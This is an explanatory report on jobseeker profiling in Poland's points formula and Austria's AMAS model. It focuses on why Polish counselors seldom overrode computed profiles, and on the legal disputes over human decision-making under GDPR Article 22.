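# Counselor overrides of jobseeker profiling in Poland and Austria

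## Why employment services score jobseekers and leave a counselor in charge

Jobseeker profiling sorts unemployed people into groups, by a score or by a predicted chance of finding work, so that an employment service can decide how much help each group gets. Poland did this nationwide from 2014 to 2019 with a points formula. Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), built a statistical model for the same purpose in the second half of the 2010s. The model was officially called the labour-market-chances assistance system (AMAS), but most Austrians knew it as the "AMS algorithm". In both countries the computed group was officially a recommendation, and a counselor, the job-office employee who interviews the jobseeker, could replace it. Polish counselors hardly ever did so. Austrian regulators and courts argued for five years over whether counselors there had enough real power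 to replace the recommendation for the system to be lawful.

### Too many jobseekers, too few places

A public employment service registers people who are out of work, checks what they are entitled to, pays benefits in some countries, and tries to get them into jobs. It does this last task through counseling, job placement and what economists call active labour market programmes, which provide help such as training, subsidised jobs, apprenticeships and start-up grants, as distinct from cash benefits. People also register for reasons that have little to do with these services. In Poland, only 17 per cent of the unemployed received unemployment benefit in 2012, but registration gave all of them free public health insurance, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. Job offices complained that this rule filled their caseloads with people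 who could not or would not take up work.

Active employment programmes cost money, and there are never enough places. Fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed Poles got any form of active programme in 2011. Polish law gave priority to groups it considered at greater risk in the labour market, but just before the reform those groups included around 90 per cent of the unemployed. The law therefore did little to narrow the choice, and staff in each office decided who got a place. In 2012, with registered unemployment at 13.4 per cent and more than two million people out of work, the labour ministry began work on profiling. More money for programmes was politically and economically hard to win, so the ministry set out to redraw the target groups and regain some control over who got the places.

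Similar pressure led Austria to consider profiling jobseekers. *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* (Bachberger-Strolz, 2020) traces the debate there to about 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for active programmes. Officials wanted to target the spending better, and it was a more or less open question whether some groups of unemployed people should get less support, or none.

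The economic case for profiling is that it can reduce deadweight cost, the money a service spends on people who would have found a job anyway. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a survey of richer countries, lists this as one of the main savings that accurate profiling can bring. An office that can tell early who will leave the register without help can spend its time and training places on the rest. The United States had a national profiling system running in 1996 and Australia had one in 1998.

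This argument has a gap, because predicting who will stay unemployed doesn't identify who would benefit from a course. Bachberger-Strolz stresses this difference and cites an evaluation of profiling in Kentucky that Berger and colleagues published in 2001. The Kentucky model predicted the length of benefit claims reasonably well, but re-employment services helped people with long predicted claims about as much as people with short ones. Directing services to people with long predicted claims therefore didn't improve efficiency, although it may have been fairer. Countries also disagree about which group should come first. Most of those that profile concentrate on people with poor prospects, but under Austria's AMAS, people with medium prospects would have received the most funding, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports. Because a score alone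 settles very little, someone has to set a policy for using it, and someone has to apply that policy to each jobseeker.

### A points formula and a fitted model

Desiere and colleagues distinguish three ways of sorting jobseekers, which many countries combine. An office can follow simple rules about age, schooling or time out of work. Flanders did so until October 2018. Its employment service aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve, even though a 55-year-old was less likely to find a job than a younger person with the same education. The rule reflected the political priority given to youth unemployment more than it reflected risk. An office can also leave the sorting to its counselors. German counselors interview a newly unemployed person for about an hour and then record whether they expect that person to be easy or hard to place.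 Finally, an office can use statistical profiling, in which analysts use the records of past jobseekers, whose outcomes are known, to fit a model that converts a new jobseeker's characteristics into a probability.

Poland's system, though complex, belonged with the simple rules because it never estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work. Officials wrote a questionnaire, assigned points to the answers and set the boundaries between three groups, from Profile I, with the highest presumed employability, to Profile III, with the lowest. Profile II had the widest access to programmes and Profile III had almost none. The ministry tested variants of the formula on pilot data until one divided the unemployed in proportions the ministry had chosen beforehand.

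AMAS did estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A research firm working for the AMS applied logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the service's own records. One outcome was whether a person would spend at least three of the next seven months in unsubsidised work. The AMS called the resulting probability the integration chance, or IC value, and used it to place the jobseeker in a high, medium or low group. Desiere and colleagues list the model's accuracy as 80 to 85 per cent.

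Counselors had different grounds for disputing a score in Austria and Poland. Austria's AMAS score was a forecast of whether a jobseeker would find work, so it could later be checked against the outcome. A Polish profile made no prediction that could be checked, so a counselor who disagreed with it could argue only that the person needed different help from what the profile allowed. That is a judgment about need, which is hard to prove to a superior. Polish counselors had more influence over the score itself, however, because they entered most of the answers behind it, whereas the Austrian model drew on administrative data.

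### Why governments curb discretion and also keep it

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public on the state's behalf "street-level bureaucrats". In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that they in effect make policy. Their rules are vague or conflicting, they have more clients than time, and no superior can watch every encounter. So they develop routines to cope, and citizens experience government policy largely through these routines. One of the most common is to favour the clients who seem most likely to succeed. A counselor with a few hundred clients and two training places works under the same conditions.

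Ministries have reason to want control over counselors' discretion, since two counselors may treat the same person differently and neither may be able to explain why. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur describe, but do not share, the hope behind many public-sector algorithms that software will apply the law objectively and cheaply, with little or no room for staff discretion. The Polish ministry had a more specific motive. Local government had run the job offices since 2000, so the ministry could not simply tell them how to allocate programmes, but it could propose legislation and develop the software that every office used.

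There is only limited evidence that a formula is also more accurate than a counselor. In a Swiss trial that Desiere and colleagues describe, counselors estimated how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed, and only half of them could see a model's forecast. Counselors tended to underestimate the duration and to avoid very short or very long estimates. The model had the same faults to a lesser degree and was right in about 60 per cent of cases. Sweden's employment service found that its model identified more of the people who went on to long-term unemployment than counselors did, but it also raised many false alarms. When both kinds of error were counted, the model and the counselors performed similarly. Both studies had flaws. The Swiss data stopped at 150 days of unemployment, and some of the Swedish counselors may have consulted the model before making their own predictions.

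Bachberger-Strolz points out that a model with 60 to 80 per cent accuracy puts between a fifth and two fifths of people in the wrong group, which is one reason to keep a person in the process. Another is legal. The Polish statute required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, and no questionnaire with fixed answers can list every need in advance. Staff may also object to profiling. A US Department of Labor official, quoted by Bachberger-Strolz, said in 2018 that after decades of practice, the biggest difficulty with profiling in the United States was still winning over front-line employees, who did not want to be told whom to serve. Letting counselors overrule the computer costs a ministry little and answers all of these objections, at least in principle.

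### Words for what counselors do with a computed group

Suppose the Polish software places a woman in Profile III, and her counselor thinks she would do well on a bookkeeping course that only Profile II can offer. If the counselor changes the profile to II and records the change, that is an *override*: a recorded decision to replace the computed group with another. The *override rate* is the share of all profiled cases in which this happens, so that three replacements among a hundred profiled jobseekers make a rate of 3 per cent. (The actual Polish rate was below 4.)

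The counselor may also do nothing, for different reasons. *Nominal discretion* is authority that exists in the rules but that its holder can seldom or never use, as when the counselor may change the profile but has ten minutes per client and a manager who queries every change. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a result because a computer produced it, as when the counselor has doubts during the interview but drops them after seeing "Profile III" on the screen. Or the counselor may get the woman onto the course by using *input discretion*, which is influence over the result through the answers a counselor enters. For example, the counselor ticks a more hopeful answer about the woman's readiness to work, the software returns Profile II, and the records contain no override.

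Automation bias has experimental support outside employment services. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell markedly, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS treats lack of authority as a separate problem. An operator may doubt the output and still let it stand, for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. Training might help with automation bias, but it would not help a counselor whose manager punishes mistakes.

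### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The counselor's role also matters under European Union law, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing", which can include profiling (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right applies when the decision "produces legal effects" for the person or "similarly significantly affects him or her". Decisions about access to a training course or a wage subsidy could plausibly meet that test.

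Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The contract exception is of little use to a public agency handing out training places, and consent is doubtful when the person depends on that agency for an income. In practice, an employment service that wants to automate the decision therefore needs a law that allows it. Where an exception applies, the service must still protect the person's rights. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide for the public from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, mentions the right to obtain human intervention as one such protection.

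An employment service can avoid the restrictions in Article 22 of the GDPR if a human makes the decision, because the decision then does not rest "solely" on automated processing. That defence may fail if the counselor only passes on what the screen shows. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice, in its ruling on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle and not just a right for individuals to invoke. An override clause is therefore a legal safeguard for the service as well as a practical one for the jobseeker, so the service has an interest in describing it generously. Article 22 matters mostly for Austria, because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, four years after Polish profiling began, and the Polish system fell on constitutional grounds.

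The wording of GDPR Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that would have weakened the article. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, notes that a draft compromise among the member states left that change out. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament still had to settle its own.

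### The two cases in dates

- 2012: Poland's labour ministry starts work on profiling.
- March to May 2014: the Polish parliament amends the employment statute and the minister issues a regulation on profiling. Job offices begin to profile that year.
- About 2015 to 2016: Austria debates how to target its programmes, and the AMS commissions a statistical model.
- 2016: a Polish administrative court confirms that the secret points formula is public information.
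- 2018: Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rules against the legal basis for profiling.
- 2019: Poland withdraws profiling.
- August 2020: Austria's data protection authority bans AMAS, some months before its planned nationwide launch. The AMS deletes the system's data that autumn.
- 18 December 2020: the Federal Administrative Court finds for the AMS.
- 21 December 2023: the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturns that ruling and orders a fresh review.
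- 1 September 2025: the Federal Administrative Court finds for the AMS again, on the ground that counselors kept the final decision, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records. The AMS says that it will not revive AMAS.

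## How Poland's points formula sorted the unemployed

When the Polish parliament created the three profiles in March 2014, it specified the help allowed under each but not how to decide who belonged in it. Two months later, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2014), a regulation by the labour minister, partly filled this gap by requiring job offices to consider a person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. Distance covered age, sex, education, skills and experience, disability, time out of work, place of residence and access to modern means of communication. Readiness included effort in looking for work, availability, and reasons for wanting a job and for registering.

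The weights and the boundaries between the profiles were in the software, not the regulation, and the ministry kept them secret. They became public because a news site published leaked documents in 2014 and Warsaw's administrative court, the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie (2016), ruled against the minister in a case about access to public information.

### From 24 answers to one total

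The profiling tool was an electronic questionnaire inside SyriuszStd, the software used by all of Poland's roughly 340 county job offices. It had 24 questions, all of which had to be answered before the software produced a profile. The software filled in eight from the person's registration record: age, sex, education, work experience, foreign languages, disability, length of unemployment, and any record of refused offers or missed appointments. The counselor filled in the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. Each answer, or sometimes each combination of answers, carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant lower presumed employability.

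*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) includes many of the scores. The selection below adds two from a later study of the formula, one for foreign languages and one for one to two years out of work.

| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| Education | Lower-secondary or less 8; higher education 0 |
| Foreign languages | None 7 |
| Time out of work | 24 months or more 6; 12 to 24 months 2; under 6 months 0 |
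| Age | 50 or over 5; 25 to 39 0 |
| Sex | Woman 1; man 0 |
| Main reason for registering | Pre-retirement benefit 8; social assistance 5; health insurance 4; unemployment benefit 2; help finding work 0 |
| Would you register if you had other health insurance? | No 4; yes 0 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own? | No, the agency should find it for me 7; yes, with or without support 0 |
| A minimum-wage job or no job? | No job 7; the job, under certain conditions 1; the job 0 |
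| When can you start work? | Cannot tell 8; immediately 0 |

Some of these points concern obstacles that any employment service would want to know about, but others are closer to marks for attitude. A person who wanted work only for the income got 2 points, and one who wanted it because other people expected it got 6, while "keeping active" scored zero. When asked what they could do to improve their chances, jobseekers got the 8-point penalty only if they said they were not prepared to do anything. One of the approved answers was to work without a contract. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract, so willingness to accept illegal employment counted in a jobseeker's favour. Other approved answers, such as moving house or working abroad, went beyond what the law could require of an unemployed person.

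Scores ranged from 0 to 155. The formula put people with 22 points or fewer in Profile I, those with more than 22 and up to 59 in Profile II, and those with more than 59 in Profile III. Only men could score zero, because every woman started with one point.

Published accounts differ on the last step of the calculation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a plain sum of all the points. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that the software assigned each answer to either a distance variable (D) or a readiness variable (R), added up the points for each variable, and applied coefficients before comparing the result with the boundaries. The first method gives D + R and the second gives *a*D + *b*R, which are equal if both coefficients are one. The known scores fit a plain sum. The highest scores for sixteen of the questions add up to 99, so the other eight would have to add up to 56, an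 average of 7 each, to make 155, and the 8-point ceiling allows that. Officials could still have applied coefficients to the same points afterwards, or used them in only one version of the formula, which they revised more than once. The examples that follow use the plain sum.

### A worked tally

For example, a healthy 35-year-old woman has a degree, speaks a foreign language, lives in a large town and lost her job three months ago. Her registration record adds 1 point, for her sex. In the interview, she says that she registered mainly for health insurance (4 points), that she would not have registered if she had been insured some other way (4), and that the agency should find her work because she has no chance of finding it herself (7). If everything else scores zero, her total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 7 = 16, and the software proposes Profile I.

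If she also cannot tell the counselor when she could start work, that answer adds 8 points. Her total rises to 24, and the software proposes Profile II instead. Officials regarded such an answer as a sign of weak motivation, yet it gives her access to training courses and subsidised jobs that were mostly unavailable under Profile I. Of her 24 points, 23 come from what she said in the interview, or at least from what the counselor entered.

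The same answers produce a higher total if the woman has a less fortunate background. If she is 52 (5 points), left school after the lower-secondary stage (8), speaks no foreign language (7), has been out of work for more than two years (6) and lives in a remote village (5), her total is 55. If she has also written no job application in the past month, she gets another 4 points and reaches 59, which still leaves her in Profile II. If she then says she would take a minimum-wage job only under certain conditions, she gets one more point and moves to Profile III, which excludes her from nearly every programme. A man with the same record and answers would have 59 points and stay in Profile II.

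Points for wanting health insurance were common. In the first half of 2019, about 41 per cent of the people who registered gave insurance as their main reason, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska 2020), a retrospective on the five years of profiling. The questionnaire thus penalised people for honestly reporting a choice that the law had given them.

### What each profile gave and took away

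| | Profile I | Profile II | Profile III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0–22 | 23–59 | 60–155 |
| Help | Job placement; other programmes only in "justified" cases | Placement, counseling, training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and start-up grants, if funds allowed | Outsourced services and optional special programmes, seldom available |
| Duties | Job search | Job search and participation in programmes, with loss of entitlements for refusing | No duty to look for work or join regular programmes |
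| Longest action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |

More points therefore brought more help up to 59, but people above that score got almost none. The reason for the lower boundary was the usual concern about deadweight cost. Offices could still make exceptions for people in Profile I, and they did. In Flaszyńska's breakdown of the help that offices recorded over the whole period, start-up grants made up 5.0 per cent of the entries for Profile I and 3.2 per cent of those for Profile II. These are shares of recorded actions, not of people, but they support Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's doubts about whether the restriction on Profile I did much to stop offices from favouring their strongest clients.

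The restriction on Profile III was much tighter. Apprenticeship referrals made up 9.9 per cent of the recorded help in Profile II and 0.8 per cent in Profile III, where about three fifths was talks, advice and information. In principle the group had its own programmes, but local offices rarely ran them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded in 2019 that the lack of support had helped to entrench their unemployment.

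Profile III had one advantage, which was that people in it kept their health insurance without having to look for work or cooperate. People in the other groups could lose their registration, and the insurance that came with it, if they failed to do either. This made Profile III the best result for someone who had registered only to be able to see a doctor, but the worst for someone who wanted a bookkeeping course. It was impossible to tell these two people apart by their total points, because 60 points might come mostly from stated attitudes or mostly from age, schooling and living in a village with no bus.

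Each profile came with an action plan, a schedule of steps that the counselor drew up with the jobseeker. The regulation allowed an office to profile someone again during the plan if the person's circumstances changed, and required it to do so if the plan ended without a job. A jobseeker in Profile III could therefore wait almost two years to be profiled again. Flaszyńska reports that when the ministry surveyed job offices in the spring of 2016, 287 of the 327 that replied considered the lists of permitted help unsuitable.

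### How officials arrived at the points

The ministry largely developed the formula before the law, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, who reconstructed the sequence from internal documents and interviews with twelve participants. Work on the formula began in June 2012. A first version, with questions and provisional scores, existed by 31 January 2013, six months before the ministry published its draft of the statute. The ministry tested the questionnaire on some 6,000 unemployed people in 24 job offices between July and September 2013, and settled the final version that December. It released the draft regulation, which listed the factors to consider, only on 30 December. One participant recalled that the draft law was "top secret", so the team did some things "a bit in the dark".

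The team consisted of ministry officials and of managers and front-line staff from eight job offices. They drew up the questions, the permitted answers and the initial scores through what interviewees called brainstorming, disputes and discussions, and drew only loosely on profiling research. At an early stage, each answer carried the letter a, b or c instead of a number, and the most frequent letter decided the profile. A statistician joined later to adjust the scores and calibrate the formula, after the team had made most of the important choices.

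The ministry had decided beforehand to put 20 per cent of the unemployed in Profile I, 60 per cent in Profile II and 20 per cent in Profile III. Part of the statistician's task was to bring the pilot group as close to these proportions as possible. In an internal report, the ministry justified the split by "practical, economic and strategic considerations". Nobody had worked out how many people were in an easy, moderate or difficult position. The split cut the priority group from around 90 per cent of the unemployed to 60 per cent, but officials did not announce that they had set such a figure.

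In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 and altered the formula to match, without telling parliament or the public. It estimated in its own documents that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or "hundreds of thousands of people".

The formula met neither target for long. Official year-end figures for 2015 to 2019 put about 2 per cent of the unemployed in Profile I, 63 to 68 per cent in Profile II and 29 to 35 per cent in Profile III. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), a short account published by a Berlin research institute, gives similar figures. Flaszyńska gives an average of 80 per cent for Profile II, which is hard to reconcile with the official figures unless it counts all the profiles that offices assigned rather than the people registered on a given day. On the official figures, Profile III, which had almost no access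 to programmes, was about twice as large as the ministry had intended. Flaszyńska attributes the drift to the economic recovery, as people with better prospects found jobs and those who needed intensive help stayed on the register. The formula's cut-offs were fixed, so they did not adjust to this change.

### The case for one formula

The ministry wanted a common standard to replace a system that left the choice to each office. Critics said the old system's results were opaque, varied from county to county and favoured better-qualified people. In its handbook, the ministry warned of the "error of subjectivity" when staff allocated help without a mathematical tool, and officials promised to divide money on the basis of rational grounds and measurable values. With one formula in one program, the same entries would produce the same proposal in every office in the country.

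In a 2015 report that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur quote, the ministry wrote that the algorithm's prompts had "significantly reduced" the variation in criteria and decisions among employees. This is plausible for the profiles themselves, since counselors nearly always accepted what the software proposed. It is less convincing for places on programmes. Two thirds of the unemployed were in Profile II, so at the 2011 level of provision there would still be about five eligible people for each one who got help, and the local office still chose among them.

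Job offices had an interest in the formula too. Staff on the design team shared the common complaint about people who registered only for insurance. They could not change the law that allowed this, and the labour ministry had tried and failed to get the finance ministry to agree to a change. Some participants openly described the algorithm as a way around a bad law. A points formula that nobody outside the administration could read was a poor way to settle the complaint, even though the complaint may well have been fair. People who lost access to programmes could not find out that officials had made such a decision, so they could not contest it.

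### Checking the formula as a measuring instrument

The ministry also defended the formula as scientific. It spoke of variables, a standardised questionnaire and a pilot, and cited a statistic called Cronbach's alpha as final confirmation that the results could be trusted. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) tested that claim against the ministry's own statistical reports and a survey of staff in 190 job offices, and concluded that the tool failed basic standards at nearly every stage.

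The formula used jobseekers' answers to interview questions. Jobseekers had to answer truthfully to an official who could strike them off the register, and they lost their unemployed status if they refused to be profiled. Two thirds of the surveyed counselors thought that jobseekers had trouble with some of the questions. Two of the broadest questions sounded open-ended but had closed lists of 23 and 13 answers, which the counselor was not supposed to show. During the pilot, people had named obstacles such as homelessness, a criminal record or a lack of contacts, but none of these was on the list, and there was no "other" option. In the survey, 61 per cent of counselors said that in at least half of their interviews they heard an answer that fitted no option.

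Another problem was that the Polish designers borrowed their model from psychometrics, the measurement of hidden traits such as mathematical ability, instead of predicting an observable outcome. A psychometric test assumes that the trait causes the answers, for example that pupils solve more problems because they are better at mathematics. The designers assumed a hidden "employment potential" with two parts, distance and readiness, and used age, sex, education and place of residence as indicators of distance. Taken literally, this means that a person's distance from the labour market determines their age and place of residence.

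Cronbach's alpha belongs to the same tradition. It measures how far the items on a scale vary together, and for *k* items it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Researchers usually want an alpha above 0.7, but the ministry settled for 0.6. Alpha is calculated directly from the points for each answer, so changing the points changes alpha, and the ministry's reports contain pages of such changes. The readiness scale's alpha rose from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7. The distance scale's alpha was still below 0.6 in December 2014, when a simulation suggested that new scores could raise it to 0.661. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues call this practice torturing the data. It would explain some strange results in the table of points, such as 7 points for speaking no foreign language but only 2 for having been unemployed for one to two years,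 although long unemployment is a well-documented obstacle to finding work.

Some of these criticisms are weaker than others. The designers broke several assumptions in ways that tend to make alpha too low, so the scales may have been more consistent than the ministry's figures indicate. A points list also does not have to measure a hidden trait. A government could openly decide that age counts for 5 points and a lack of schooling for 8 to set who should come first, and alpha would then be irrelevant. But the ministry presented the profile as a measurement of the person, so it needed evidence that the scores corresponded to something real, such as a person's chances of finding work or need for help.

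The ministry never ran such a test. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it relied instead on its counselors' reactions. In one internal report, it judged the tool adequate because job-office staff had not shown "mass opposition" to the profiles. In another, it proposed trusting counselors' intuition and treating each override as a sign that the formula had assigned the wrong group. Counselors replaced the computed group in only 0.58 per cent of cases in the first months of profiling, so by this reasoning the formula was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The ministry also acknowledged in its statistical reports that counselors were avoiding overrides.

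## Why Polish counselors almost never changed a profile

Polish counselors had replaced the profile that the software proposed in 0.58 per cent of all profiling cases, or about one in 170, according to a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the directors of job offices. Yet 49.3 per cent of counselors had used the option at least once. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites both figures and calls the altered cases marginal.

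### Cases, counselors and a ceiling

The two figures are compatible because one is a share of cases and the other a share of counselors. If each counselor had profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, a rate of 0.58 per cent would mean 1.4 changes per counselor, or 2.8 for each counselor who made any. If those changes had fallen on counselors at random, about 74 per cent of counselors would have made at least one. Only half did, which suggests that some counselors used the option repeatedly. The estimate is rough because counselors also profiled people who registered during the year, but including those interviews would widen the gap between the expected and actual shares.

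The 0.58 per cent figure covers the start of the scheme. According to Flaszyńska, job offices began assigning profiles on 27 May 2014. The ministry's letter apparently dates from 4 September 2015, so the count can cover little more than the first fifteen months. During that time, offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new registrants.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections of profiles at "below 4 per cent" but give neither a period nor a denominator. They take the figure from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, a study of how counselors supervised the algorithm. That study's sources include ministry evaluations that run from 2014 to the third quarter of 2016, so its figure probably covers a longer period than the letter does. "Below 4 per cent" is also consistent with a rate of 0.58 per cent. If the rate did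 rise after the first year, one possible reason is that counselors were no longer rushing to profile the whole register.

Even at 4 per cent, overrides would have had little effect on who got help, and at the early rate they had almost none. About 30 per cent of the unemployed were in Profile III. Even if every override in the early data had moved someone out of that group, only about 2 per cent of its members would have left it this way.

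### Two studies of the same reluctance

In their 2022 study, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why counselors seldom overrode a tool that they criticised. A summary of the larger research project, published by NCN, Poland's National Science Centre, describes plans for a representative survey of job offices and for case studies in four localities, with 64 in-depth interviews. The researchers concluded that counselors' reluctance depended on context. They found causes in national policy and in the way offices worked, as well as differences between individual counselors.

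In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) developed this into a general framework and applied it to the Polish case, again using mixed methods. Earlier research on human oversight had focused on the limits of human thinking, such as automation bias. The framework adds the setting in which people work. It combines Lipsky's approach to street-level bureaucracy with research on how people use computers, and sorts the influences on oversight into four kinds: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish job offices provide examples of each, although some fit more than one kind.

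### Changing a profile took more work than accepting it

The design of the software is the clearest example of a technological influence. Suppose again that the software places a woman in Profile III, and her counselor wants to send her on a bookkeeping course that only Profile II allows. Once the counselor has entered the answers and the software has displayed the profile, the counselor can accept it without explanation. To move the woman to Profile II, the counselor must type a justification into the system. The software logs the change, and the ministry can see it. The software also displays a warning, highlighted in green, to "remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system".

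Counselors had to give a reason only when they changed a profile. A counselor who accepted Profile III for someone, and so closed off almost every programme to that person for up to two years, did not have to give one. There are good reasons to ask for a justification. Another person should be able to check the grounds for a decision about someone's access to training, and the typed reasons could have helped the ministry see where its formula went wrong. The ministry did produce a report on why counselors changed profiles, using qualitative data from 2014. But if it had wanted careful decisions above all, it could also have asked for reasons when counselors accepted Profile III.

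Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's 2018 article gives the justification required for an override as one cause of the low override rate, because it took time and the ministry might check it. The article does not describe any penalties, and the ministry was not the counselors' employer. The log made a counselor's disagreement with a profile visible to people outside the meeting, while agreement attracted no attention. The 2022 study discusses this electronic surveillance as a matter of policy, which is reasonable because officials had to decide that the software should work this way.

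### A power meant for dishonest answers

In its 2014 handbook for job offices, the ministry told counselors that they could change a profile when they sensed "the discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska connect this advice with a wider suspicion of jobseekers. Policy-makers and front-line staff expected people to make false statements to get services they had no right to. This was also why the ministry wanted counselors to keep the list of possible answers hidden.

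Staff also suspected some people of trying to get less help. Flaszyńska writes that the questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet, and that some people gave answers meant to put them in Profile III so that the office would lose interest in them. Counselors believed some of these people preferred to work off the books. Suspicion could therefore justify moving someone down for exaggerating their motivation or up for pretending to have none.

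This advice did not cover a jobseeker who told the truth. If the woman who wants the bookkeeping course scores over 59 points because of her age, her schooling and the village she lives in, her attitude matches her answers. Her counselor objects to the formula, which gives those facts too much weight or leaves out what she could do with some training. The statute's requirement of "appropriate" help supported changing her profile, but because the handbook's advice was about suspicious answers, the counselor would have had to justify the change in writing on other grounds, which readers might not accept.

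The ministry left the final decision to counselors, but it also promoted profiling as a way to reduce the differences between their decisions, and every override added to those differences. The 2022 study calls the policy ambiguous. Counselors could have read it as either encouraging or discouraging overrides.

### Fifteen to twenty seconds per question

Workload is the clearest organisational influence. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor responsible for getting them into work, according to ministry data in the 2018 article, and the ratio was higher in some offices. The figure depends on which staff are counted; an OECD assessment of Polish employment services gives 95 clients per job-office employee in the same year, but 863 per vocational adviser, a more specialised job. The reform gave front-line staff a new task but did not address the shortage of staff.

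In one understaffed office that researchers visited soon after profiling began, interviews lasted about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. In December 2014, records from all offices nationwide showed a mean of 5.2 minutes. The counselor had sixteen questions to answer during the interview, which left just under 20 seconds for each, including the time to explain it, listen to the reply and find the nearest option on the list. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes at most, or no more than 15 seconds per question. These figures do not prove that interviews became shorter, because a few long ones can pull a mean well above the typical length.

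A written justification that took two minutes would have lengthened the average interview by more than a third while other people waited. It was also hard to argue that the formula had misjudged someone after a four-minute conversation, particularly when the software's questions took up most of it. Many offices held interviews in open-plan or shared rooms, although the law required confidentiality. A jobseeker might not want to mention a debt, an illness or a prison sentence there, even if it would have justified a different profile.

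Lack of time probably does not explain everything. Registered unemployment fell during the profiling years, and the number of clients per employee had halved to 48 by 2022, according to the OECD. If workload had been the only obstacle, overrides should have become more common as it fell. Given the ceiling of 4 per cent, they could have increased only slightly, at least up to 2016.

### Bonuses, managers and the cost of moving someone up

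The ministry's policy reached counselors partly through their managers, whom the 2022 study describes as intermediaries. Managers had their own reasons to care about who got help, because the same reform gave extra money to offices that placed more of their programme participants in work. Offices could share this money among staff, and Flaszyńska writes that employees, whose pay was low, often saw the bonus as an additional month's salary.

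One senior manager told the researchers that they encouraged staff to use the exception for people in Profile I to help motivated clients who were likely to find work. "You have to pick raisins and invest in them," the manager said. The exception let counselors help these clients without changing their profile. Counselors didn't need to change a profile to withhold help either, because people in Profile II had only the right to apply, and there were never enough places. The profile restricted counselors mainly when they wanted to offer a regular programme to someone in Profile III.

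A change in those cases also caused the counselor the most trouble. In one office, counselors met people in Profile II as often as once a week and people in Profile III as rarely as twice a year. Moving someone from Profile III to Profile II therefore meant many more appointments, and it added a candidate who looked less likely to improve the office's results. One counselor considered it "a big plus" that people in Profile III needed so little attention, since many of them were not interested in a job or were too ill to take one. "It is like I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers," the counselor said of such a client. Staff in the offices the researchers visited seem to have sincerely believed that this arrangement suited both counselors and clients.

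Jobseekers put little pressure on counselors to reconsider a profile, because they had no right of appeal and some did not know they had been profiled. In a research interview, one jobseeker remembered the counselor's questions but had not realised they were for profiling, did not know the result, and asked what the three profiles were.

### Who was responsible for the decision

The fourth kind of influence, professionalism, covers counselors' skills and what they saw as their job. Flaszyńska argues that the people who prepared staff for profiling didn't stress enough that it was meant to support their own assessment of a client, not replace it. Job-office employees also had little training in working with difficult clients. Many concentrated on reading out the questions and didn't know how to respond when a client didn't understand one.

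Flaszyńska particularly criticizes staff for excusing their limited help by saying that a person's profile ruled it out. In many cases staff seem to have treated profiling as a bureaucratic duty. Flaszyńska points out that counselors assigned the profiles and could change them. That is a fair reply to anyone who says that the computer decided, but it assumes that counselors were free to act on their own judgment. Flaszyńska's article also describes their independence as limited and calls the rigid link between profiles and permitted help a serious mistake.

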